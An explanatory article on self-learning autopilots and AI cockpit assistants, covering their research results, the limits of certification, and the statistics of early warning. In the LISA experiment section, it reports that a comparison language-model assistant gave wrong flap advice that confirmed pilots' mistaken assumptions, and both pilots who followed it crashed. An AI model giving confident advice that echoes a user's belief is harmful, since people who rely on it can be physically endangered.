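# Self-learning autopilots that detect danger before pilots do: how their safety can be assured

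## What is a self-learning autopilot, and what can one do today?

An autopilot steers an aircraft without constant input from the pilots. The Sperry Corporation developed the first one in 1912. This device linked gyroscopic heading and attitude indicators to the elevators and rudder, so that an aircraft could fly straight and level on a compass course. Autopilots in modern airliners can also climb, follow a stored route and land at suitably equipped airports. Engineers wrote the rules for these systems by hand.

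Since the 1990s researchers have also built learned autopilots, which are flight controllers that get at least part of their behaviour from training on recorded flights or in a simulator. Advocates hope that a learned autopilot will keep flying in conditions where a conventional one disconnects, and that it might detect a developing emergency before the crew does. Before it can carry passengers, somebody has to show that it is safe, but aviation's established methods for doing so are based on the assumption that people wrote the software line by line.

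### What a conventional autopilot does, and when it stops

Most autopilots work by feedback. Suppose the pilot selects 10,000 feet and the aircraft is at 9,900. The autopilot measures the error *e*, here 100 feet, and computes a command *u* from it:

*u* = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d · d*e*/d*t*

The first term makes a larger correction when the error is larger. The second adds up past error, which removes a small persistent offset, and the third damps the response when the error is changing quickly. This is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. Engineers choose the three constants *K*, often with different values for different speeds and altitudes, and test the result. In practice the loops are nested, with an outer loop that turns an altitude error into a desired climb rate and an inner loop that turns the climb-rate error into a movement of the control surfaces.

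A layer of written logic decides which of these loops is active, and some of it handles emergencies. *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, a document from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes the automatic emergency descent on the Airbus A350, which has no learned components. If the cabin loses pressure, the system alerts the crew. If they do not react within 15 seconds, it engages the autopilot and starts a rapid descent. If the aircraft was following a stored route, the system also moves it about three nautical miles to the right of that route.

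An autopilot that follows written rules works only within certain limits. AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, reported a bulletin from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the Boeing 787, whose autopilot failed to capture the localizer, the radio beam marking the runway's centreline, when the aircraft met the beam at more than 40 degrees. Accidents can also happen when a crew misunderstands the rules. In 2013 the pilot of Asiana Flight 214, approaching San Francisco in a Boeing 777, selected an autopilot mode with a target altitude above the aircraft, and the autopilot began to climb. According to the journalist Kelvey, the pilot switched it off and pulled the throttles to idle, probably expecting the automatic throttle to hold the speed, but it was no longer doing so. The aircraft slowed, stalled and hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

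A conventional autopilot is also designed to disconnect when its sensors disagree or the aircraft leaves the range its control laws were designed for. The pilots then fly by hand. On Air France Flight 447, in 2009, ice crystals probably accumulated in the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disengaged. All 228 people on board died. Aerospace America treats the accident as typical of the rare situations that today's mix of automation and human pilots fails to handle. The University of Malta's *Smart Artificial Pilot*, a project on AI that flies and communicates with the crew, starts from the same problem, that automation drops out in abnormal situations and adds to the crew's workload when they are least able to handle it.

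However, designers deliberately made autopilots hand back control, because they could not foresee every situation and left the unforeseen ones to pilots. A learned autopilot that stays engaged has to handle those situations itself.

### Three meanings of "self-learning"

The simplest kind of learning is imitation. Researchers record what the pilot saw on the instruments (the state *s*) and what the pilot did (the action *a*), then adjust a function π until the total squared difference between π(*s*) and *a* is small. The method's weakness appears only when the function controls the aircraft, because the two then form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next input. A small mistake can carry the aircraft into a state that isn't in the recordings, where the function has no example to follow and its next mistake may be larger.

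Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The designer writes a reward, for instance points for staying on course and a heavy penalty for a crash, and the controller tries actions in a simulator, millions of times if necessary. Training favours whatever raises the expected sum of future rewards, Σ γ^*t* *r*t, where *r*t is the reward at step *t* and γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which an "actor" network issues the control command and a "critic" network estimates the long-run value of the current policy. Training can find manoeuvres that no pilot demonstrated, but it can also exploit an error in the simulator or a badly chosen reward. The US Air Force has flown controllers of this type on the X-62A, a modified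 F-16. Researchers also combine reinforcement learning with imitation, as in *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (2024), which works from a limited stock of pilot demonstrations.

In both cases the learning normally ends before the aircraft takes off. The aircraft flies with a frozen model, whose parameters no longer change once it is approved and installed. In online learning, the controller's parameters keep changing in flight, as they did in the experiments that NASA and Boeing flew on a modified F-15B. The best-known system described as a "self-learning autopilot" does no online learning, although the phrase suggests that it does.

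### The Intelligent Autopilot System

That system comes from University College London. Baomar and Bentley (2021), in *Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners beyond the current limits*, describe an autopilot for large jets that takes off, navigates to another airport and lands, all inside the flight simulator X-Plane. It learns by imitation, using plain supervised learning carried out offline. Kelvey wrongly describes the software as adjusting itself according to the outcomes of its own commands, and a report that Honeywell prepared for NASA wrongly attributed to it a method that infers a pilot's goals. Baomar and Bentley corrected the Honeywell report in their paper.

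The system consists of 22 small neural networks, each with one task. A neural network here is a formula containing numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the formula's outputs match recorded examples. Most of the 13 networks in the 2021 paper take a single number as input, and many work in pairs. In one pair, the first network takes the difference between actual and desired altitude and outputs a desired climb rate. The second takes the difference between actual and desired climb rate and outputs a command to the elevator trim. A conventional autopilot has the same nested structure but uses hand-chosen constants instead of learned curves.

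A hand-written program, the Flight Manager, sits above the networks. It tracks speed, altitude and distance to the next waypoint, determines the phase of flight, and activates the networks for that phase. It calculates where to begin the descent with a pilots' rule of thumb, dividing the height to lose by 100 and then by the descent angle. Losing 9,000 feet at 3 degrees therefore takes about 30 nautical miles.

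The training data came from one simulated Boeing 787 flight from London Heathrow to Birmingham, flown by Captain Khalid Al Hashmi of Oman Air, who had more than 9,000 hours of flying experience. The system exchanged data with the simulator every tenth of a second. Al Hashmi took off by hand, engaged the aircraft's autopilot for the climb and cruise, and took over again at around 1,500 feet for the landing. For altitude, climb rate and most of the speed control, the system was therefore trained largely on the standard autopilot's behaviour rather than the captain's.

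Training changed each weight *w* by a standard rule:

Δ*w*(*t*) = −ε · ∂*E*/∂*w*(*t*) + α · Δ*w*(*t*−1)

Here *E* is the error on the recorded data. The learning rate ε was 0.1, and the momentum α, which carries over part of the previous change, was 0.9. Training continued until the mean squared error fell to about 0.01 or less.

In routine flight the networks did well but did not always fly smoothly. When the researchers asked for six different climb and descent rates, the learned system's average was closer to the target than the standard autopilot's in all six. However, its rate swung more widely in five of the six, and it oscillated when holding altitude. Baomar and Bentley suspect the cause was the trim network, which they had trained to do two jobs at once. That network and its partner had both met the training criterion, so a small error on recorded data does not guarantee smooth behaviour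 when the networks are controlling the aircraft.

The landings in extreme weather drew the most attention. The hardest test had a 50-knot wind blowing straight across the runway, gusts up to 70 knots, shifting wind direction and strong turbulence. The learned system kept the aircraft within 0.05 degrees of the runway centreline on all 10 approaches, while its earlier version did so on 4 out of 10. The standard autopilot disengaged every time, so the learned system can't be compared with it in this weather.

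To get one, the researchers eased the conditions by reducing the turbulence and changing the wind direction to 360 degrees, apparently along the runway. The direction still shifted by up to 70 degrees.

| Staying within 0.05 degrees of the centreline, eased conditions | Learned system | Standard autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| On final approach | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| On the runway after touchdown | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

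This difference is too large to put down to chance, but the comparison was with the autopilot of the simulator's 787 model, which may not behave as Boeing's own does in a real aircraft. The result was also more mixed on the glideslope, the standard 3-degree descent path. The learned system's average was closer to the target, at 3.03 degrees against the standard autopilot's 2.93, but it varied more around that average. And 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate of nearly 14 percent.

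Baomar and Bentley also tested statistically whether the learned system's average performance was "equivalent" to that of the pilot or the standard autopilot, using a margin of 0.8 for every quantity. This is strict for altitude, where it means less than a foot. But for the angle to the runway centreline it means 0.8 degrees, which is 16 times the limit the paper sets for a safe landing, so a finding of equivalence on that measure is almost uninformative.

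They also claim that the system lands in weather beyond the ability of experienced human pilots. No human flew the extreme landings, so the claim rests on the limits within which pilots may land. Al Hashmi, whom the researchers asked to assess the system, gave a 38-knot crosswind as an example. He added that the limit sometimes reflects how controllable the aircraft is rather than the pilot's skill. The simulated 70-knot gust is therefore outside the conditions in which anyone has checked the real 787, and it is an open question how accurate the simulator is there. Al Hashmi's assessment was favourable overall, but he rated the system as an "intermediate" pilot, wanted to see it in a full-motion simulator, and thought it needed training on more scenarios and malfunctions.

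### Emergencies: reaction more than anticipation

The 2021 paper mentions emergencies only briefly and refers to the researchers' earlier work for details. In papers from 2016 and 2017, they trained networks to handle engine failure and fire, a rejected take-off, an emergency landing and a go-around (abandoning a landing and climbing again). An early prototype had ten networks. In a summary of that stage, the blogger Gaskell reported good laboratory results with a failed engine and with extreme turbulence, but noted that a real product would need hundreds of networks. Baomar himself gave the demonstrations in this earlier work, and according to the 2021 paper he has no piloting experience. The networks therefore imitate an informed amateur in emergencies, and the captain's later flight did not change this because it included no emergency.

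Most of these manoeuvres begin after something has gone wrong, such as an engine failure or a fire. Only the go-around regularly comes before any harm. The published flight-control networks are also reactive. Each converts a current reading into a current command or a desired rate of change, and none estimates how likely the aircraft is to be in trouble a minute later. This may be adequate for flying through a crosswind, but it does not provide early warning.

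Baomar appears to see the gap himself. Speaking to Kelvey, he raised the problem of how an autonomous system could recognize that something is wrong while the relevant sensors still give normal readings. The Intelligent Autopilot System does not yet solve this problem, and its published results all come from simulation.

### What flies in 2026

Real aircraft now fly with AI on board. The most visible civil example is Merlin Pilot, from the American company Merlin Labs. For CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026), a reporter rode in a single-engine Cessna Caravan in Rhode Island while the system flew. A language model interpreted instructions from a mock air traffic controller, and a synthetic voice answered over the radio. A test pilot in the left seat said "Authorize" before the aircraft turned to its new course. Later the system flew the approach to touchdown in a slight crosswind.

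The aircraft is labelled "experimental". Merlin has completed hundreds of test flights and is still working towards FAA certification. Its chief executive does not present the system as a near-term step to pilotless airliners. The military may adopt it first. Merlin has a US Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring it to C-130 cargo aircraft, and Unmanned Systems Technology also reports plans for the KC-135 tanker.

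It is less clear how much of Merlin Pilot's flying is learned. CNN reports that artificial intelligence handles many of the normal tasks of piloting, but the only model it specifies is the one that processes language. The software that moves the controls could be trained, hand-written or a mixture. In 2019 and 2020, Airbus had a modified A350-1000 taxi, take off and land automatically with a safety crew aboard. According to Kelvey, Airbus used images from hundreds of piloted flights to develop software that recognises the runway, so the learning was in perception rather than control. Perception errors can still put an aircraft in the wrong place, but they require different tests from control errors.

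No learned system appears to be approved to operate the flight controls of a civil aircraft. In 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described AI in commercial aviation as still at the decision-support stage, with flight-critical roles yet to come. Automatic landing also had a long wait. The US Army Air Corps demonstrated it in 1937, but regulators began certifying it only in the early 1970s, a Smithsonian curator told Kelvey.

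### What certification asks for

To begin certification, engineers ask what would happen if each function of an aircraft failed or misbehaved. They sort the effects into classes by severity, and more severe effects must be less likely. The figures below are the conventional ones for airliners in American and European guidance. The guidance for small aeroplanes such as Merlin's Caravan allows somewhat higher probabilities.

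| Failure condition | Typical effect | Conventional limit per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly reduced margins or heavier workload, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew may no longer cope reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million | B |
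| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A learned autopilot with full control could push an airliner into the ground during a landing, which is a catastrophic failure condition, so it would have to meet the requirement in the last row of the table.

Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor breaks, but they have no comparable way to estimate how often a program contains a fatal mistake, because software does not wear out. A mistake in it causes a failure every time the circumstances that trigger it arise. Certification therefore requires a disciplined development process for software instead of a measured failure rate. The accepted standard for that process is DO-178C, and the process is stricter at each level from D up to A.

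Traceability is central to DO-178C. Developers connect each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, those to lines of code, and all of them to tests. In the Airbus emergency descent, for example, "If the crew has not reacted within 15 seconds, engage the autopilot" can become a few lines of code with a timer, and a tester can check what happens at 14 seconds and at 16. A reviewer can also work backwards from any line of code to the requirement behind it. Developers have to explain or remove code that has no such requirement.

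A trained network does not fit this scheme. Its code is short and easy to trace. It multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds the results, applies a fixed curve, and repeats. The network's behaviour comes from the weights, and no requirement explains why one of them is 0.37 and not 0.52. Code coverage tests are also less useful. At level A, developers must show that their tests exercise every decision in the code, but a simple network of the kind Baomar and Bentley use contains hardly any decisions. One test input may run every line and show nothing about how the network will respond to the next input. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, regulators must also assess the training data and the methods used to validate the model alongside the software, and retraining a model raises new certification questions.

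Baomar and Bentley believe that their design avoids the difficulty because small separate networks are not a "black box". They are partly right, since an engineer can plot the complete response of a network with one input and compare it with a requirement, which nobody can do for a large network that reads camera images. But each plot covers only one network, and the oscillations in Baomar and Bentley's tests appeared when the networks flew the aircraft together.

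An ordinary frozen neural network gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same input, so another common objection, that neural networks are nondeterministic, is weaker than it sounds. Sanjiv Singh, who heads the autonomy company Near Earth Autonomy, told Kelvey that DO-178C cannot accommodate neural networks for this reason, and that an aircraft flown at a water tower a hundred times might turn left 40 times and right 60. His description better fits a system that learns online or chooses at random. However, a frozen network can respond very differently to two inputs that look nearly alike to a person, and a developer who tested only one of them would not know.

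Regulators are adapting the existing principles to such software, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into levels according to how much they take over from people. Singh would prefer a test more like a driving test, in which the computer flies a set distance and performs standard manoeuvres. Like the simulated flights from Heathrow to Birmingham, that would measure everyday competence, but it would provide little evidence about failures that occur once in a billion flight hours.

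## Can a machine recognise an emergency before the pilots do?

Baomar left open how a system could notice trouble while its sensors still give normal readings. Researchers have mostly worked on easier versions of this problem. Some compare the aircraft's state with past accidents or check where the pilot is looking, and many search flight-recorder data for signs of a bad landing. Most of these systems only warn or advise, and not all are purely learned. Whether their alerts count as "early" depends on which event they must precede.

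### Earlier than what?

Lead time is a subtraction:

*L* = *t*ref − *t*alert

Here *t*alert is the moment of the alert and *t*ref is a later moment that the researcher chooses. Suppose an airliner approaches the runway too fast, and a system gives an alert 40 seconds before touchdown. The pilots notice the excess speed 30 seconds before touchdown and pull back the throttles 5 seconds after that. Their last chance to abandon the landing safely comes 5 seconds before touchdown. The alert's lead time is 10 seconds if *t*ref is when the pilots notice the speed, 15 if it is when they pull back the throttles, 35 if it is their last chance to abandon the landing, and 40 if it is touchdown.

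| Reference moment | Lead time in the example | How researchers can find the moment |
|---|---|---|
| The pilots recognise the danger | 10 seconds | Questions or eye tracking, usually in a simulator |
| The pilots first act | 15 seconds | Control inputs in the flight recorder |
| Last recoverable point | 35 seconds | Calculation or repeated simulation |
| Touchdown | 40 seconds | Flight recorder |

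A researcher who counts back from touchdown would report 40 seconds of warning, although these pilots gained only 10. They would not need an alert 20 seconds before touchdown, because they would already have noticed the problem. It might still help a distracted crew, who would have 15 seconds left to go around.

All of these reference moments have drawbacks. Recorders store a pilot's first action but not what the pilot has understood, and that action may be the wrong one. A pilot who pulls the nose up because the aircraft will not climb has acted without recognising that it is about to stall. The last recoverable point depends on how fast the researcher assumes the crew will respond. Some pilots never recognise the danger, so an average over those who did leaves out the flights on which an alert would have helped most.

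An average lead time also leaves out missed alerts. One remedy is to set a required lead time and count how often the monitor fails to meet it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) does this for a monitor that predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and scores the prediction by its nearest neighbours in the data. A run counts as a miss if the monitor has given no alert by 0.25 seconds before a failure, even if it gives one later. Versions that used only the current state did worse, which suggests that forecasting helps. However, a quarter of a second is too short for a pilot to understand an alert and respond to it.

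### LISA: warnings drawn from past accidents

A simulator experiment provides the most direct evidence that a machine can alert pilots to something they would otherwise miss. In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested LISA (Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive), a cockpit assistant they developed at MIT and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs. LISA receives the same data as the pilot, such as airspeed, bank angle, engine speed and fuel. It uses written rules and machine learning to compare this data with reports of accidents and near-accidents, and gives short spoken and written warnings without being asked. It has no access to the controls, so it is not an autopilot.

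The researchers randomly assigned 23 volunteer pilots to use either LISA or a comparison assistant, which was the large language model Claude 3 Opus with a searchable library of aircraft manuals, flying videos and runway information. The comparison assistant answered only when the pilot asked it something. The pilots knew they were testing an AI assistant, but not which of the two was the comparison.

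Everyone flew a simulated Beech G36, a small single-engine aircraft, out of the mountain airport at Telluride. The researchers modelled the two scenarios on real accidents in similar conditions. They loaded the aircraft to its maximum weight and set the temperature to 39°C, which made the air as thin as it normally is at about 14,000 feet.

In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off. The only sign was a tachometer reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute, below the normal 2,650 to 2,700. To pass, a pilot had to reject the take-off.

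The aircraft in the second scenario was mechanically sound, but the researchers placed it at the start of a runway that slopes uphill towards a box canyon. Taking off the other way was safer, but a light wind made the uphill direction look right. The pilot also had to leave the flaps up, contrary to the usual practice in training aircraft, and avoid pulling the nose up when the climb faltered. Each pilot had up to two attempts.

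| Pilots who passed | With LISA | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Partial engine failure: rejected the take-off | 80% | 0% |
| Mountain departure: climbed to 14,500 feet | 100% | 36% |

In the first scenario, every pilot with the language model took off, lost control and crashed. In the second, two of the eleven pilots with the model asked it about flaps. It recommended extending them slightly, which helps most training aircraft but reduced this one's performance, and both pilots crashed. The wrong answer matched what most pilots already assumed, so it removed a doubt that might have led them to check the handbook again. Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025), an article about the project, attributes "several accidents" to the flap advice, but the experiment documented two.

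No group flew without an assistant. Arnold and colleagues argue that pilots without one would have realised they were the control group. That is a fair point about blinding, but it means the results compare LISA with another assistant, not with ordinary flying. The nine pilots who stopped using the language model before the second scenario are the closest to an unaided group. From the published totals, five of them crashed and four reached 14,500 feet, which suggests that most of the crashes in the comparison group did not depend on bad advice. But these nine had chosen to abandon the assistant, and they had all just crashed in the first scenario.

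The sample is small. Arnold and colleagues do not give the size of the LISA group, but its 80 percent pass rate would fit eight passes among ten pilots. If there were ten, chance is unlikely to explain the difference in either scenario, but the true pass rate in the first could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The study also excluded any pilot who declined to fly in such conditions, and it had too many private pilots and too few airline pilots to be representative. Everyone flew alone on home-simulator equipment, in an aircraft most of them did not know.

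The developers also ran the evaluation themselves and have a commercial interest in its outcome. According to Scientia, Robertson is president of Dynamic Object Language Labs, and the team is turning LISA into a line of products called "First Officer".

The experiment's results include outcomes but no times, which limits their value as evidence of early recognition. In the engine-failure scenario, LISA's warning must have come before the last recoverable point for the pilots who rejected the take-off, but nobody knows by how much. It is also unclear how much the warning depended on learning. The pilot's own instrument showed the low engine speed, and a hand-written rule comparing that reading with the normal range could have triggered the same alert. Several of LISA's other messages, such as reminders to set the flaps and raise the landing gear, resemble a spoken checklist.

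Both scenarios also needed a warning, so the experiment can't show how often LISA would give unneeded alerts on uneventful flights. LISA draws on NTSB accident reports, and the researchers took their scenarios from such reports, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform in a kind of accident that nobody has yet investigated.

### Air-Guardian: comparing where the pilot and the network look

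Air-Guardian monitors the pilot as well as the scene ahead, and it can take control. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*. They started with a neural network that had learned to fly by imitating two hours of expert flights through a simulated canyon. The network receives the same raw image as the pilot. An algorithm works backwards through the network to estimate how strongly each pixel influenced its command. The researchers treat the resulting saliency map as the network's attention, and they measure the pilot's attention with an eye tracker.

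To compare the two, the system reduces the map to one point, its weighted centre:

*d* = Σ *w*i *x*i / Σ *w*i

Here *x*i is the position of pixel *i* and *w*i is its weight in the map. If three quarters of the weight is on a waypoint and the rest on a canyon wall, the centre is a quarter of the way from the waypoint to the wall. The system measures the distance between this centre and the pilot's gaze. The pilot flies unless the distance exceeds a threshold, in which case the guardian network takes over. (The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but its text describes the rule this way.) In the simulator the guardian then had complete control, and the researchers tuned the threshold by hand to balance the pilot's freedom against overall performance.

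A single point summarises the map well only if the network puts most of its weight on one thing. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network whose map singled out the waypoint, because a more common type spread its weight over several places. They acknowledge that other networks would need a more elaborate comparison.

In the simulator test, six people each flew ten times alone and ten times with the guardian. Collisions fell from 46 percent of flights to 23 percent. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.0004, but a standard comparison of the two sets of 60 flights gives about 0.01, and flights by the same six people are not independent. Some benefit is still likely. However, the testers had no training in the task, and the researchers say they chose them mainly because the guardian does not fly better than a professional pilot. The result therefore shows that a moderately good autopilot can help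 novices.

In a second test, six people steered a real quadrotor drone towards a red camping chair, each making eight flights with the guardian and eight without. With the guardian, the drone's average top speed was about 30 percent lower, and its largest deviation from the straight path was about 17 percent smaller. The researchers interpret both as signs of a lower risk of hitting something. The evidence is statistically strong for the lower speed but borderline for the smaller deviation.

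Yin and colleagues write that comparing attention could identify risky actions "much earlier" than a system that waits for the aircraft to leave a safe region. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* makes the same contrast with traditional autopilots. The researchers did not measure this advantage in either test, since they recorded no lead time and did not fly a conventional safety system for comparison. Stephanie Gil, a Harvard computer scientist outside the project, was more cautious, telling MIT News that the method has the "potential" for earlier intervention.

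A difference in attention is also not the same as an emergency. A pilot might look away from the waypoint because another aircraft has appeared, and if the network had never learned to treat aircraft as important, it would take control from the better-informed pilot. When the pilot's gaze and the saliency map agree, the guardian does not check the pilot's commands, so a pilot can look straight at an obstacle and still fly into it. Yin and colleagues concede that their framework cannot fully guarantee safety for this reason, and propose adding explicit safety constraints.

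### Predicting bad landings from flight recorders

Flight recorders provide far more data than these small experiments. Many airliners carry a quick access recorder, which stores up to 2,000 measurements during each flight for the airline to analyse afterwards. Researchers use the recordings to train models on undesirable but fairly common events, such as hard landings, where the aircraft hits the runway with too much force, and long landings, where it touches down too far along the runway. They also study unstable approaches, where the aircraft breaks the airline's limits, for instance on speed or rate of descent, close to the runway.

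Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, started with 37,929 Airbus A320 flights. They counted a landing as hard if the vertical acceleration reached 1.5 g, one and a half times normal gravity, and found 282, or about one in 134. They kept these and 422 normal landings chosen at random, and discarded the rest.

FlightLLM turns 32 recorded parameters into a list of features, such as the time from 20 feet to touchdown, and labels each on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". A conventional statistical model first predicts whether the landing is hard. A language model then receives the labels, the prediction, and the most similar normal and hard landings in the data, and gives its own assessment with reasons. In one example, the language model correctly identified a late flare, the pitch-up just above the runway that slows the descent.

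The published percentages correspond to a test set of 141 flights, 56 of them with hard landings. Converted into flights, the results for four of the models are:

| Model | Hard landings caught, of 56 | Unneeded alerts, on 85 normal landings |
|---|---|---|
| FlightLLM with DeepSeek | 36 | 6 |
| FlightLLM with GPT-3.5 | 38 | 8 |
| SDTAN, an earlier network for hard landings | 44 | 16 |
| A standard convolutional network | 47 | 23 |

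The models that caught more hard landings also gave more unneeded alerts. Xu and colleagues accept the misses because they designed FlightLLM to explain events to safety specialists, not to raise alarms. Hard landings were about 50 times as common in the test as in the original flights, so a much larger share of alerts would be unneeded in service.

More importantly, none of these figures measures early warning. Each recording runs from 30 seconds before touchdown to touchdown, and the features include the aircraft's pitch and speed at touchdown, so the lead time is zero. In the late-flare example, the aircraft fell the last 20 feet in 2.25 seconds, and a warning based on that time would have come only at impact.

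*A Dual Two-Stage Attention-based Model for interpretable hard landing prediction* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports better precision and recall than earlier methods, on 37,920 flights. Precision is the share of a model's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of events it catches. The two papers share authors, and their datasets differ by only nine flights, so they probably use much the same recordings and do not independently confirm each other.

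Hard landings may be difficult to predict earlier because much of what causes them happens very late. *Hierarchical regression analysis of FOQA data to predict touchdown G* (Chan, Sharma and Wheeler, 2026) studied 182 Boeing 787 landings, adding information to a statistical model in roughly the order it became available. Wind speed and flap setting explained about 4 percent of the variation in touchdown force. Adding the flare and the pilot's final control movements raised the total to only 14 percent. The final movements made the largest contribution of their own, about 5 percent, and pushing the stick forward in the last 50 feet added 0.08 g on average.

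The study used a simple linear model and a small sample, mostly of normal landings, so a larger study with a more flexible model might find stronger early signs. But if pilots often cause hard landings in the last few seconds, a system can't predict those landings a minute ahead. It could at most identify approaches where a late mistake is more likely.

For unstable approaches, the warning can come sooner. DataBeacon (2021), a company that analyses aviation data, set a prediction point before the critical point at which an approach counts as stable or unstable. At 140 knots, each nautical mile between the two points gives an airliner's crew about 26 seconds of warning. DataBeacon's model had to limit both missed events and false positives, because a false positive could cause an unnecessary go-around and extra work for air traffic control.

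*E-Pilots* (2022) describes a system that predicts hard landings during the approach to help the crew decide whether to go around. Cranfield University, a partner in the project, says the project combines this prediction with an algorithm that monitors the crew's mental state, and planned to demonstrate the combination in a simulator. *Human machine collaboration in Drones Risk Assessment* (2025), from another European project, SafeTeam, reports that researchers tested a digital assistant for stable approaches with several airline pilots in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich. Simulator trials like these could record when a crew recognises the problem, which studies of flight-recorder data alone cannot do.

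Some published scores look better than they are. *Predicting Pilot Misperception of Runway Excursion Risk*, for example, describes a decision-tree model with 99 percent accuracy, but accuracy alone means little when events are rare. On the full set of A320 flights, a program that never gave an alert would be right 99.3 percent of the time and catch no hard landings.

*Mapping Real Flight Data to Weighted Directed Networks* reports precision and recall of about 93 percent for early warning of a tendency to land long. These are averages over the flights with and without the event, so the share of long landings it caught may be lower. In one pattern it found, an excessive landing roll made an excessive total landing distance 13.6 times as likely. The roll is part of that distance and begins after touchdown, so this pattern gives no early warning. *A Long Sequence Time-Series Forecasting Method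 for Early Warning* (2025) is closer to what is needed because it forecasts how a flight will develop and measures how efficiently the model warns. It used about 3 million rows of recorder data, but far fewer flights, since each flight produces many rows.

### Too few accidents, and too many harmless precursors

Researchers train models on hard and long landings because they can't train them on crashes. Almost 38,000 flights included only 282 hard landings, even with a low threshold for counting a landing as hard. Chan and colleagues give 1.75 g as the typical limit for a large airliner. Engineers must inspect an aircraft that lands harder than that, but even most of these landings cause no injuries.

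A model that does well on ordinary hard landings may not do well on accidents, which can have different causes. In 2019 Aeroflot Flight 1492 landed overweight after an unstable approach and hit the runway at 5.85 g. The landing gear punctured the fuel tanks, and 41 people died in the fire. A model trained on ordinary hard landings has learned mostly about small errors in the flare, so its test score does not show whether it would have recognised the danger on that approach.

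Researchers can avoid needing accident examples by training a model on normal flights to flag anything unusual. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a version in which a second model, trained with experts' judgements, classifies each statistical oddity as operationally significant or a false alarm. This could in principle catch a kind of emergency that has never happened before. But somebody still has to decide which oddities matter, and accidents are so rare that there is little evidence to check those decisions against.

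The second weakness concerns precursors, which are conditions that make an accident more likely. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the example of an aircraft's speed at the start of its descent, which may help predict excessive speed at 1,000 feet. This sign would appear many minutes before landing, so a great deal can still change, and most flights that show it will end safely. Similarly, Kaya and colleagues write in *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* (2025) that unstable approaches can be symptoms of an accident but do not all end badly.

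*On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds* (2011) tried to predict go-arounds from airport conditions such as traffic and delays, and found that an alert would have to be on much of the time to catch most of them. Models and data have improved since then. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024), a study of New York's JFK airport, describes a model that updates the probability of a go-around as the flight approaches. Its developers hope to alert both pilots and controllers. However, a go-around is a decision, not an emergency, and the same study notes that this decision varies between airlines and individuals, so a model trained on go-arounds partly learns the habits of crews.

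Pilots' corrections also distort the records. If a pilot notices that the aircraft is heading for a hard landing and goes around, the recorder shows no hard landing. A researcher would therefore label the flight as safe and count an alert on it as unneeded, even if the system had recognised the danger before the pilot did. To check whether the alert was justified, the researcher would have to replay the approach in a simulator without the pilot's correction, and the result would depend on how faithful the simulator is.

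## How accurate and how early must a warning be?

Each time an alerting system checks for danger, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Danger is developing | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| **System gives an alert** | Correct alert | Unneeded alert |
| **System gives no alert** | Missed alert | Correct silence |

Most systems compute a score that rises with the apparent risk, and give an alert when the score passes a threshold. Because the score usually climbs as a danger develops, a lower threshold produces earlier alerts and catches more dangerous flights, but it also triggers more alerts on safe flights. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of dangerous flights caught against the share of safe flights that trigger an alert. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. A better curve requires better information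 or a better model.

Demanding more lead time usually makes the curve worse, because a dangerous flight looks more like a safe one the further it is from trouble. Suppose the scores of safe and dangerous flights follow two bell curves of equal width. Ten seconds before the last recoverable point, the two averages are four standard deviations apart, but a minute before it they are only two apart. The unneeded alerts in this invented example are:

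| Dangerous flights caught | Safe flights with an unneeded alert, 10 seconds ahead | Safe flights with an unneeded alert, 1 minute ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 12% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 36% |
| 99% | 4.7% | 63% |

Catching 95 percent of these dangers a minute ahead would mean unneeded alerts on more than a third of safe flights.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are unneeded

Unneeded alerts can far outnumber correct ones even if they occur on very few flights, because almost every flight is safe. Suppose danger develops on 1 flight in 100,000, and a system catches 99 percent of these cases but gives an unneeded alert on 0.1 percent of safe flights. Over 10 million flights, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and give about 10,000 unneeded alerts, so only about 1 alert in 100 would be correct.

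The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = *p* · *h* / (*p* · *h* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

Here *p* is the probability of danger on a flight, *h* is the share of dangerous flights caught, and *f* is the share of safe flights with an unneeded alert. For half the alerts to be real, *f* must be about *p* · *h*, which is close to 1 in 100,000 flights and a hundred times lower than in the example. Raising *h* from 99 to 100 percent would make almost no difference.

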